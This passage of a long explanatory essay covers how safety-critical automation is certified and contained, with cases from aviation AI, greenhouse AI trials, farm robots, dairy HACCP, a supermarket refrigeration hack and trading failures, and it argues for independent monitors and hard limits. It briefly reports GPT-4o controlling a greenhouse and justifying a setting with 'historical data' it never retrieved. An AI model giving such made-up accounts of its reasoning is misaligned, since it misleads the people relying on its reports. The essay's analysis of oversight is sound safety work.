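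Simulation is a stronger objection now than it was in 1993. With 10,000 computers each running 100 times faster than real time, a company could collect three billion simulated hours in about four months. But to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the simulator has to include the events that occur about once in a billion hours, in realistic proportions, and its designers know least about those events. Simulated hours are very good for finding faults but give little support for such a low failure rate.

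Testing can support weaker claims. Showing that a system stays within the limit for major failures, 10⁻⁵ per hour, takes about 300,000 hours of operation without one. Ten aircraft flying continuously could collect those hours in about three and a half years.

### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property for every input in some range. Much of the research on verifying neural networks has used the same set of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The system's designers calculated the best advice for a vast number of situations and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many avionics computers. Researchers then trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

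Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: no turn needed, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Each network is tiny by current standards, with 300 artificial neurons in six layers between input and output, and about 13,000 trained parameters in total.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that could prove properties of neural networks. Each neuron in these networks calculates a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. For example, suppose a neuron computes h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3. If the sum is positive, its largest possible value is 2 − 1 = 1. Otherwise h is 0. Checking these two cases proves that h never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

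A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear constraints. It searches for an input that breaks the property and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Another property was that "no turn needed" should never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found inputs that violated this property in 35 of the 36 networks it checked.

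Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a series of them and on how both aircraft move. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the whole encounter and found situations in which the networks' advice led to a collision, even under generous assumptions such as perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and another aircraft that only flies straight ahead. The proofs also usually assume exact numbers, whereas the aircraft's computer rounds them, and they cover only the properties that someone thought to specify.

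Verification has become much faster since then. Tools in an annual competition that began in 2020 now settle most of the ACAS Xu properties in seconds or minutes. The competition has also included an image-recognition network with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the properties tested on such large networks cover only inputs very close to a particular one. For example, a property might state that small changes to some pixels of one photograph will not change the network's answer.

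It would be more useful to prove that the network detects every aircraft in view. This is hard for a network of any size, because nobody can define mathematically which patterns of pixels show an aircraft. ACAS Xu was a good subject partly because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can state what the network should do. Even for functions of this kind, practice lags behind research. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library on work from 2021 to 2024, describes great potential in collision avoidance but also continuing uncertainty about how to certify it.

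### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed a process called learning assurance to replace the parts of the old process that do not work for machine learning. It aims to provide justified confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen before.

Imagine a network that warns pilots when the aircraft is likely to run off the end of the runway. Based on the account that Bezzecchi and his co-authors give of EASA's guidance, the work would go roughly as follows:

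1. Engineers define the operating domain, such as the aircraft type, approach speeds, runway lengths and weather.
2. They write requirements for the data, which must be accurate, correctly labelled and representative of that domain. They keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. They train the model and record the data, settings and software, so that an investigator can later reconstruct how this particular version came about.
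4. They test the trained model on the independent data, add noise and unusual conditions, and estimate how much worse it could perform on new inputs.
5. They transfer the model to the aircraft's computer and show that the installed version performs as well as the one they tested. Ordinary software and system tests follow.

Engineers need the fifth step because they usually train a network on powerful computers, using software unsuitable for an aircraft. Compressing the model or rounding its weights can change its answers to inputs close to a decision boundary. Tests of the trained model would not reveal these changes, and a proof about the trained model might not hold for the installed version.

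The second step is probably the hardest to complete convincingly. If ten conditions can each take five values, they form nearly 10 million combinations, and no airline has landing data for all of them. The team might have plenty of data on wet runways and on high-altitude airports but very little on wet runways at high-altitude airports. Engineers have to argue that the model will behave sensibly between the cases in their data, and the available mathematical bounds are often too loose to help with large networks.

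EASA also wants explanations for developers, who need enough insight to trace a fault, and for pilots, who need to know how far to trust a warning while there is still time to act on it. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that authorities should ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

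According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that the industry's draft standard concentrates on the development process rather than the finished model. The FAA wants measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The objection is reasonable, since a careful team can still produce a bad model. But these measurements are subject to the limits that Butler and Finelli described, so neither kind of evidence seems sufficient by itself for critical functions.

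### What regulators have proposed and approved

EASA sorts AI into three levels by its role. At level 1 the AI assists people, at level 2 it works with them and can act under their supervision, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. This scale is separate from the development levels A to E, which depend on the consequences of failure.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers levels 1 and 2 and both supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning, with other techniques to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA told the aviation training publisher Halldale that it was deliberately limiting how critical the first AI systems may be, and that safety-related systems may not keep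 learning in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that developers would instead have to train new versions offline and introduce them through a documented change process.

The limit on criticality is somewhat uncertain. EASA's earlier guidance excluded software at levels A and B. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone blog 120magl and so a weaker source, says the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, which could leave room for some at level B.

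None of this is binding yet. The comment period has ended, but as of September 2026 EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, planned for 2026, will connect the general specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic control, but it had not appeared by then either. In June, EASA also released further draft guidance for comment, extending to level 3 and reinforcement learning. EASA describes this draft as an exploration for the aviation community.

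The detailed standard that manufacturers are waiting for, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. The joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, had to address about 1,800 comments after a first ballot in 2025 and was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its June annual report, and its working group page shows a draft with a target date of 31 December.

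SAE International and EUROCAE say the first edition will cover only supervised models that stay fixed in service, up to level C, and will leave out information security and human factors. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later edition, so the first would not apply to the cooling and distillation controllers that learned by trial and error, even if they were used on an aircraft.

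The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. It agreed with Collins on how to show that the altitude network complies with the rules, after Collins described the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results. The network is level D because it only makes recommendations, but it had to meet all of that level's requirements. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names warnings of runway overruns as a likely first use in Europe, followed by the detection of other aircraft.

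### What a manufacturer has to show again after retraining

When a manufacturer changes how a conventional program calculates braking distance, engineers can trace the change to the requirements, code and tests it affects, and concentrate on those. Retraining a neural network can change every weight at once, so engineers have no small set of affected parts to check.

A better average can also hide new errors. Suppose the old model is wrong in 100 of 10,000 test cases and the new one in 80. If the new model corrects 50 of the old errors, it must make 30 errors in cases the old model got right. One of those cases might be a landing on a short, icy runway, where pilots most need the warning.

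EASA's guidance requires an analysis of the effects whenever the aircraft's computer or the development environment changes, and earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over. Applied to the runway warning, its steps suggest something like this:

| Change | What the manufacturer would need to show again |
|---|---|
| New processor, same model | The installed model still matches the tested one and answers in time |
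| Retraining, same operating domain | Data quality, performance, robustness, any mathematical proofs, and the match after installation |
| New airports or weather conditions | All of the above, plus the hazard analysis, the requirements and the coverage of the data |
| Brakes applied automatically instead of a warning | Everything, starting with the failure category |

Much of this work can be automated. A company with well-kept tests and records could repeat most of the work in the second row in days, although people would still have to review the results and choose tests for new kinds of error.

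Service experience is harder to replace. A thousand aircraft flying continuously collect 730,000 hours in a month. If the model changes every month and engineers count each version separately, a month without failures supports a failure rate of only about 3 ÷ 730,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. That is just low enough to meet the limit for major failures. To support 10⁻⁷, the limit for hazardous failures, the same fleet would have to fly the same version for 41 months without a failure. Engineers could claim some credit from earlier versions, but they would first have to show that the changes had not made the model worse.

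Models that keep learning in flight are especially hard to certify. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) expects adaptive systems in safety-related functions to face significant certification challenges until engineers understand better how to assure them. The FAA plans to start with models that stay fixed once they enter service. The UK authority also mentions conventional safety monitors as a way to limit what a system with a learned component can do.

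A model that is kept unchanged may slowly get worse as airports lengthen runways and sensors age. EASA wants operators to monitor performance and detect such drift, but an airline that detects it may have to switch the function off for months while the manufacturer prepares and certifies a replacement.

### The 737 MAX

Certification can fail, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used no machine learning, and investigators did not find that it departed from its design. The error was in the design and the assessment of its hazards.

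Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic. This classification assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had tested that assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but without the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. The crews of the two aircraft had to deal with all those warnings at once.

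Change control also failed. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing did not record its updated analysis in the formal safety assessment, so the FAA's specialists may not have known about the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. But it left the aircraft in service, with new instructions to pilots, while Boeing worked on the fix.

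Flying on airliners remains extremely safe under this system, and regulators eventually grounded the aircraft and required changes, including a comparison between two sensors. But the case exposes a weakness in the plan to begin with less critical AI. A limit at level C protects passengers only if the manufacturer has put the function in the right category. Software that advises the pilot will often be put in a low category because the pilot can reject its advice, but the students in Skitka's flying experiment often failed to reject wrong advice. Before accepting a low category on these grounds, a regulator could ask the manufacturer to give ordinary airline pilots wrong advice in a simulator, along with every alarm that would sound during the real fault, and count how many reject the advice in time.

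## Greenhouses, driverless tractors and food processing

If a greenhouse computer makes a bad decision, such as underfeeding the plants, the grower may have weeks to correct it. But the crop looks healthy for most of that time, and once the harvest falls short it is too late. Slow harm like this needs different monitors from the ones that protect a water tank. Farm machines and dairies have faster hazards, which engineers have older methods for handling.

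### Four greenhouse trials at Wageningen

Wageningen University & Research (WUR) in the Netherlands runs the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in which teams write programs that grow a real crop. The programs choose set points for heating, ventilation, lamps, carbon dioxide and irrigation, and an ordinary climate computer operates the equipment to match them.

*Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the first trial. Five AI teams each grew cucumbers in a 96 m² compartment for four months in 2018, while Dutch growers ran a sixth compartment by hand. One team, Sonoma, made a higher net profit than the growers, mainly by giving the plants a lot of artificial light. In the next trial, with cherry tomatoes over six months, all the AI teams beat the growers, according to WUR's *Artificial intelligence beats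 grower in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge 2019/2020*. A lettuce trial followed in 2022.

These programs were only partly autonomous. Workers pruned and picked the cucumbers, and four of the five teams used rules from human experts to decide how many leaves to remove. When small spots of fungal disease appeared in one compartment, its team received advice to lower the humidity.

The fourth trial, in autumn 2024, was stricter. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (2025) explains that teams could never visit their plants and lost access to their software two weeks after planting. They could ask for an intervention only if the whole crop was at risk or something beyond their control had gone wrong, and each intervention carried a penalty. All the programs ran for more than two months without crashing, and all made a profit. The best one produced the equivalent of 45 kg of tomatoes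 per square metre a year, compared with about 30 kg for ordinary cherry tomatoes under lamps. Most of that advantage came from packing small plants closely, and the annual figure is extrapolated from a single autumn crop. The reference was a program written by the organisers, so this trial doesn't show whether AI beats a person growing the same crop by hand.

People still overruled the programs three times. Team Trigger's program set its watering by the readings from a scale that weighed some of the pots. Staff had instructions on how many pots to put on the scale each time they spaced the plants out, but the program mishandled the changes and stopped watering completely. Trigger also moved its harvest date by hand because its camera software misread the reds of the fruit. Another team, Tomatonuts, brought its harvest forward by about ten days because it feared whitefly, which its program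 had no data about.

Choosing the harvest date was hard. The organisers later calculated that every team had harvested 5 to 11 days too late, and that the best date would have raised profit by 17% for the winner and 50% for the runner-up. The cameras pointed down at the plants and did not capture much of the lower fruit.

### Language models as growers

The best-known crop managed by a general-purpose AI agent is a single tomato plant. Martin DeVido, a developer in Boise, Idaho, put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of it for 100 days, ending in March 2026. An unofficial summary, *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, reports that the agent read the sensors every 15 to 30 minutes and decided whether to run the pump, lamp, fans and heat mat. The plant bore six to eight ripe tomatoes. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), a page for a conference talk, reports no human interventions.

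One plant, with no comparison plant and no scientific paper, is weak evidence about reliability. The most useful detail is a crash about a month in, when the small computer that switched the equipment failed and left the plant in the dark for 14 hours. Once it was running again, the agent revived the plant. A cheap timer wired to the lamp could have kept the light on without any AI.

An agent that runs for months also has to decide what to remember. DeVido, writing as @d33v33d0 in *CLAUDE + SOL*, explains that Claude summarised each cycle and then lost the rest of what it had read. This is a sensible way to save memory, but often the only way to see slow harm is to compare the plant today with the plant three weeks ago. A separate database of raw readings would let a person or a simple program make that comparison even if the agent's summary left out the detail.

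In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) let OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, control the heater and fan of a greenhouse about the size of a large cardboard box, with a live plant inside. It followed the target temperature reasonably well. In one case, its search for past data failed, and it chose 75% heat with the fan on while citing "historical data" it had never retrieved. The failure was visible in the search log, but a grower who read only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

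Newer models have had trouble planning a whole season. In *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), three low-cost language models each ran four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year at 48 sites. Each crop took 180 days and was lost if the model stopped it early. At the end of the year, each model recommended one climate plan, which Ding and Feng scored in weather the model had not seen. The plans earned between €28.02 and €29.62 per square metre on average. A standard grower setting earned €29.34 without any experiments, and a conventional optimiser that started from that setting reached €33.62.

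When the models could read the sensors during the season, they waited for the first crops to finish before planting again in at least 94% of runs, so those readings could not influence the next planting. They stopped a growing crop only once. The optimiser used the readings, but they did not help it either. Ding and Feng note that the optimiser had knowledge the models lacked, that nobody has calibrated the simulator against a real greenhouse, and that stronger models may do better.

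### What a greenhouse lacks that a factory has

A greenhouse has a single living crop, so its operators cannot discard a bad batch, correct the settings and start again the same day, as the operators of a distillation column can. In the cucumber trial, a fault in the remote connection and several days of very little water cut one team's harvest in October. Restarting the program restored the watering, but the plants did not recover the lost growth, and the team never caught up.

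The crop also reacts at several speeds. Hemming and colleagues point out that photosynthesis responds to a change in less than a second, while harvest weight responds over weeks. A program that learns from the harvest therefore gets feedback on a decision weeks afterwards, mixed with the effects of hundreds of later decisions.

Weather and disease can create conditions that may be missing from the program's training data. Because real growing records were scarce, the 2018 teams received artificial training data from two simulation models. These models assumed that plants always had enough water and nutrients, and they included no pests or diseases. The simulated data did not cover the dry days or the fungal spots, both of which occurred within four months.

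### A crop that fails inside every hourly limit

Some of the numbers in this example are invented, but the problem is known. Hemming and colleagues describe a team that combined low light with many fruits, and an extremely high share of its young cucumbers died on the plant.

A cucumber in that trial took about 17 days from flower to harvest. If it reaches 400 g, it gains about 24 g a day on average, so 12 growing fruits on a square metre need to gain 288 g a day in total. Growers measure light in moles. If each mole produces 16 g of fruit, 18 moles a day on that square metre are just enough.

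Then the autumn turns dull and electricity becomes expensive. The controller dims the lamps to save money, and the light falls to 11 moles a day. That supports 176 g of growth, or about seven fruits.

Every hourly check still passes, because the air stays between 18 and 28°C, the humidity and carbon dioxide are in range, and the roots are moist. An hourly minimum for light would not help, because the greenhouse is supposed to be dark at night. Meanwhile the plants drop their youngest fruits, but the older ones keep growing, so the harvest looks normal for about two weeks. If the grower notices the gap on day 17 and restores the light, the flowers that open that day become cucumbers on about day 34.

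A monitor that compares growth with fruit load over several days would catch this:

ratio = (16 × average daily light over three days) ÷ (24 × number of fruits).

The ratio starts at 1 and falls to 0.87 after one dim day, 0.74 after two and 0.61 after three. An alarm set at 0.8 would sound after two dim days but not after one. The grower could then turn up the lamps or remove five fruits per square metre so that the other seven grow properly.

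The monitor needs its own light sensor and a recent fruit count, which workers made by hand in the 2018 trial. The figure of 16 g per mole also changes with temperature and carbon dioxide, so someone has to check it against the real harvest. The monitor would not detect a root disease until the damage was well advanced. A grower who walks through the greenhouse every few days may notice it sooner, so the walks are worth keeping even if the program runs for months without intervention.

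### Driverless tractors

A tractor can do its worst harm in a second, but unlike a greenhouse, it can usually be made safe by stopping it. Steep slopes and level crossings are exceptions. The main engineering problem is stopping the tractor soon enough.

If a tractor travelling at 10 km/h takes half a second to detect a person and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it stops after about 3.3 metres. At 20 km/h it needs about 10.5 metres. If its cameras can recognise someone crouching in tall maize only from 5 metres away, it can stop in time at 10 km/h but not at 20 km/h. A speed limit for tall crops would then improve safety more than a slightly better camera.

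The 2024 edition of ISO 18497, the international safety standard for automated farm machines, has four parts, which cover general design, obstacle protection, the zones in which a machine may work by itself, and how to test each of these. ISO 25119 covers the safety-related electronics and software of farm machines. To apply it, engineers rate how badly a failure could injure someone, how often people are exposed to the danger and how easily they could avoid harm. These ratings determine the required performance level, from a to e, much as a hazard study determines a safety integrity level.

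Removing the driver changes the last of these ratings. A driver who feels the steering fail can brake, but a fruit picker with her back to the tractor may not notice, so the same fault can require a higher level. ISO 25119 also deals mainly with faults in the control system, and a neural network can mistake a child for a fence post while running exactly as designed. Tests of the machine's obstacle protection have to find such errors, but they can cover only a small share of the crops, lighting and clothing it will encounter.

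A California workplace safety rule from the 1970s requires an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment whenever it is moving under its own power, with narrow exceptions for slow machines. The tractor maker Monarch asked the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to allow driverless operation, but the board refused in June 2022. The rule was still in force in 2025.

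Supporters of driverless machines reply that the driver is often the person in most danger, because overturning tractors kill many farmers and sprayers expose drivers to pesticides. This argument is strong when the field is empty but much weaker when people are working near the machine, as in a vineyard full of pickers. A rule based on who is in the field would fit the risk better than one based on whether the machine has a driver, but the second rule is easier for inspectors to check.

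The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive warnings and stop the machine remotely. It also requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, whereas manufacturers can approve many other products themselves. It is less clear whether that wording covers a network that stays fixed after training. The regulation excludes tractors under the EU's separate approval rules for farm vehicles, although it covers machinery mounted on them. It will therefore affect field robots more directly than driverless versions of ordinary tractors.

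### Pasteurisation and critical control points

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a method used in food factories, looks well suited to AI. It began in the 1960s, when the American food company Pillsbury worked with NASA and the US Army on food for astronauts. Testing finished meals could not make them safe enough, because a tested meal could no longer be eaten. The developers therefore looked for the steps in production where a measurable limit controls a hazard.

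Pasteurising milk is the standard example. In the common continuous process, hot milk flows through a holding tube that keeps it at 72°C for at least 15 seconds. If an AI chose the temperature and the flow to save energy, the plan could look like this:

| Part of the plan | At the pasteuriser | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Measured limit | At least 72°C for at least 15 seconds | Choose any setting above the limit |
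| Monitoring | A thermometer at the end of the tube, and a cap on the pump's speed | Read both, change neither |
| Corrective action | A valve sends underheated milk back to the start | Nothing |
| Record | A continuous chart of temperature and valve position | Keep its own commands in a separate log |

Capping the pump's speed matters as much as measuring the temperature, because faster flow gives the milk less time at that temperature. Milk flowing at 10,000 litres an hour takes about 15 seconds to pass through a tube that holds 42 litres. If the AI raises the flow by 10%, the milk stays in the tube for less than 14 seconds, and the thermometer still reads 72°C. American inspectors test the holding time and seal the equipment that controls it, so a dairy can't speed up the pump without being noticed.

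Like the separate shut-off on a tank, this suits AI because the limit applies to the milk and not to the controller. The valve acts within seconds, before the milk leaves the plant, and an inspector can check the record on the chart. As with the cooling plants, the dairy should also count how often the valve acts.

HACCP is much less useful where no quick measurement can indicate the hazard. A thermometer cannot show that a crop will fail in three weeks, so the cucumber monitor had to combine several days of data with a model of growth. A general-purpose agent that buys ingredients is an even harder case. If it switches to a cheaper sauce that contains peanut flour, the factory's temperature checks will not detect that the label on the packet is now dangerously wrong. The factory would need a rule that a person must check every new ingredient for allergens before it enters production.

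The plan also covers only the route its writers had in mind. In 1994 ice cream from the American company Schwan's gave an estimated 224,000 people salmonella. The ice cream mix had been pasteurised, but it then travelled to the factory in tanker lorries that had earlier carried raw eggs, and the factory did not heat it again. An AI that reroutes lorries to save fuel could create a similar risk of contamination without changing how the pasteuriser runs.

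### The attack on French supermarket refrigeration

Cold stores also have a measured limit, and attackers got around it in hundreds of French supermarkets. The attack began on the night of 11 October 2026, according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times, *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* puts the number of stores at 700. The attackers reached central refrigeration controllers over the internet, which contractors used for remote monitoring, and set off long defrost cycles. Freezers routinely defrost for short periods, so the attackers only had to misuse an ordinary function.

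ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* reports that staff at a store near Bordeaux learned of the attack at 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stockroom flooded. The cold room had reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers. The manager thought the attack had started at about 11 p.m. Cox Media Group's *Hackers target freezers, cold storage in cyberattacks* (2026) cites Le Monde as reporting that the attackers lengthened the defrost from one hour to eight so that the alarms would stay silent. The alarms still worked in at least one store, in Normandy, where a monitoring team alerted the manager that morning, but he had to throw away €3,000 of food.

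Danfoss, the Danish maker of some of the controllers, told AFP that most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received security updates. The security company Claroty had reported flaws in one Danfoss product line two months earlier, and the fix apparently did not cover the unsupported version. Investigators have not established who was responsible, and none of these reports mentions the use of AI in the attack or the refrigeration.

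The case is still relevant to AI control, because anyone who could change the controller's settings could apparently also change what counted as normal. An AI agent with the same access could do this by mistake, for example by extending the defrost to clear ice. A battery-powered thermometer with its own alarm would have woken somebody before midnight. A cut-out wired directly to the defrost heater, which no network command can alter, would have saved the food even if nobody had woken.

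### Risks to the food system as a whole

Asaf Tzachor and colleagues argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 that developers of farm AI were paying too little attention to such risks. They warned that attackers could disable connected farm machinery, that models trained on data from large commercial farms could give smallholders poor advice, and that programs rewarded for yield could encourage overuse of fertiliser and pesticide. They proposed testing new systems in closed trial environments first and involving ecologists and security specialists from the start.

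Their article was a warning based on reasoning, with few incidents to cite. The Wageningen trials have since given a mild example of the problem with rewards. In 2024 the dense planting that won the competition came with yellowing lower leaves and thin stems that made the plants hard to move. The score did not count either problem, so the programs lost no points for them. In 2023 Tzachor and other colleagues extended the argument to language models, which could advise farmers who have no agronomist to ask but could also give them wrong advice that they can't easily check.

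The French attack needed no AI. It exploited old equipment connected to the internet, and replacing those controllers is more urgent than any rule about AI (the EU's AI Act does not list food supply as critical infrastructure in any case). But adopting AI can still increase this risk, because farms, like water works, usually add connected equipment along with it.

The proposal for closed trials is easier to accept. The Wageningen compartments are close to what it describes, since they grow a real crop in a small area and have staff who can turn the water back on. But they can't show what happens when thousands of farms use the same model, or when a farm no longer has the staff who used to notice dry pots.

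## Automated trading in financial markets

Thousands of programs have acted on one another in financial markets for decades, providing evidence that a trial in one greenhouse can't. Markets also have the longest record of containing fast automated decision-makers. After the crash of October 1987, which many people blamed partly on programs that sold futures automatically as prices fell, US exchanges adopted rules for halting the whole market. Most of the programs in this record followed rules that people had written, so we can learn more from it about containing fast systems than about containing systems that learn.

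### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a faulty update to this router cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

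The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, and reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but a technician installed it on only seven of the eight servers, and no procedure required a colleague to check.

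From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight also received the 212 parent orders that Power Peg would process. These orders carried the reused marker, which activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. It bought or sold 397 million shares in 154 companies.

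Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Reverting to the previous version is also a common fallback for AI models, but it helps only if that version still works in the current system.

Knight lost $460 million over 45 minutes of trading, or about $10 million a minute. At that average rate, an automatic cut-off after two minutes would have limited the loss to about $20 million. This estimate is rough because the loss may not have grown evenly and depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares.

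A limit on the firm's holdings could have blocked the orders sooner. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Together these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit, which the router would have exceeded in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block an order. Staff had to notice the breach on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, sounded no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

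A simple program could have detected the problem and triggered the cut-off by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, without having to recognise the fault in Power Peg. The SEC noted that Knight had no such check.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, share prices collapsed for several minutes without a comparable software fault. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares. At 2:32 p.m., on a day of bad news about European government debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

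The company's program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. For the earlier sale, the company had used some manual trading and programs that took account of price.

Trading volume was a poor guide to how many contracts the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within moments, bought many of the first contracts and then traded them repeatedly with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and kept only about 200. If such trading raises the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume increases its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even though there are no new long-term buyers.

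By 2:45:28 p.m. the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave participants time to enter, change or cancel orders. The contract reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes, according to CME Group.

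The company's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising. So the pause seems to have worked by giving other traders time, without changing the program that was selling. That is encouraging for AI containment, though CME Group has an interest in the claim that the pause worked, and a single event can't show what would have happened without it. The cause of the crash is also less certain than the 2010 findings suggest. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to it through large orders he intended to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

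The pause did not protect individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but it removed many buyers at once. Some orders to sell at any price were then filled by placeholder offers to buy at a penny, while some buyers paid $100,000 a share. Afterwards the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m.

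### Limits before the trade and a switch to stop it

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block erroneous and duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker's chief executive must certify these controls every year. The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

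The EU's equivalent is more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires a set of separate controls, because each one misses something:

| Control | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders too far from the market price | Unwanted orders at normal prices |
| Maximum order size | Blocks unusually large orders | Millions of small orders, as at Knight |
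| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repeats until a named person re-enables it | A harmful strategy that trades slowly |
| Risk limit | Blocks orders that would break the firm's risk thresholds | Losses on positions within the limit |
| Kill function | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Trades the firm has already made |

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), calls the kill function essential when an algorithm "is not behaving as expected". To use it selectively, a firm must know which algorithm sent each order. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, which is harder if the algorithm has half-finished trades in several markets.

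RTS 6 also requires firms to test algorithms away from the live market, start them under cautious limits, and check each year that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. A risk team independent of the trader has to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $12 million every five seconds, so an alert to staff can't replace a limit that blocks orders automatically.

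Such controls only partly worked at Citigroup in London in May 2022. According to the UK regulators that fined the bank in 2024, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order to sell $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that split it into smaller orders and sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up window had shown the trader hundreds of warnings, but the trader could dismiss them without reading them all. A hard limit on the whole order would have protected the bank better than more warnings.

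### When the halts made things worse

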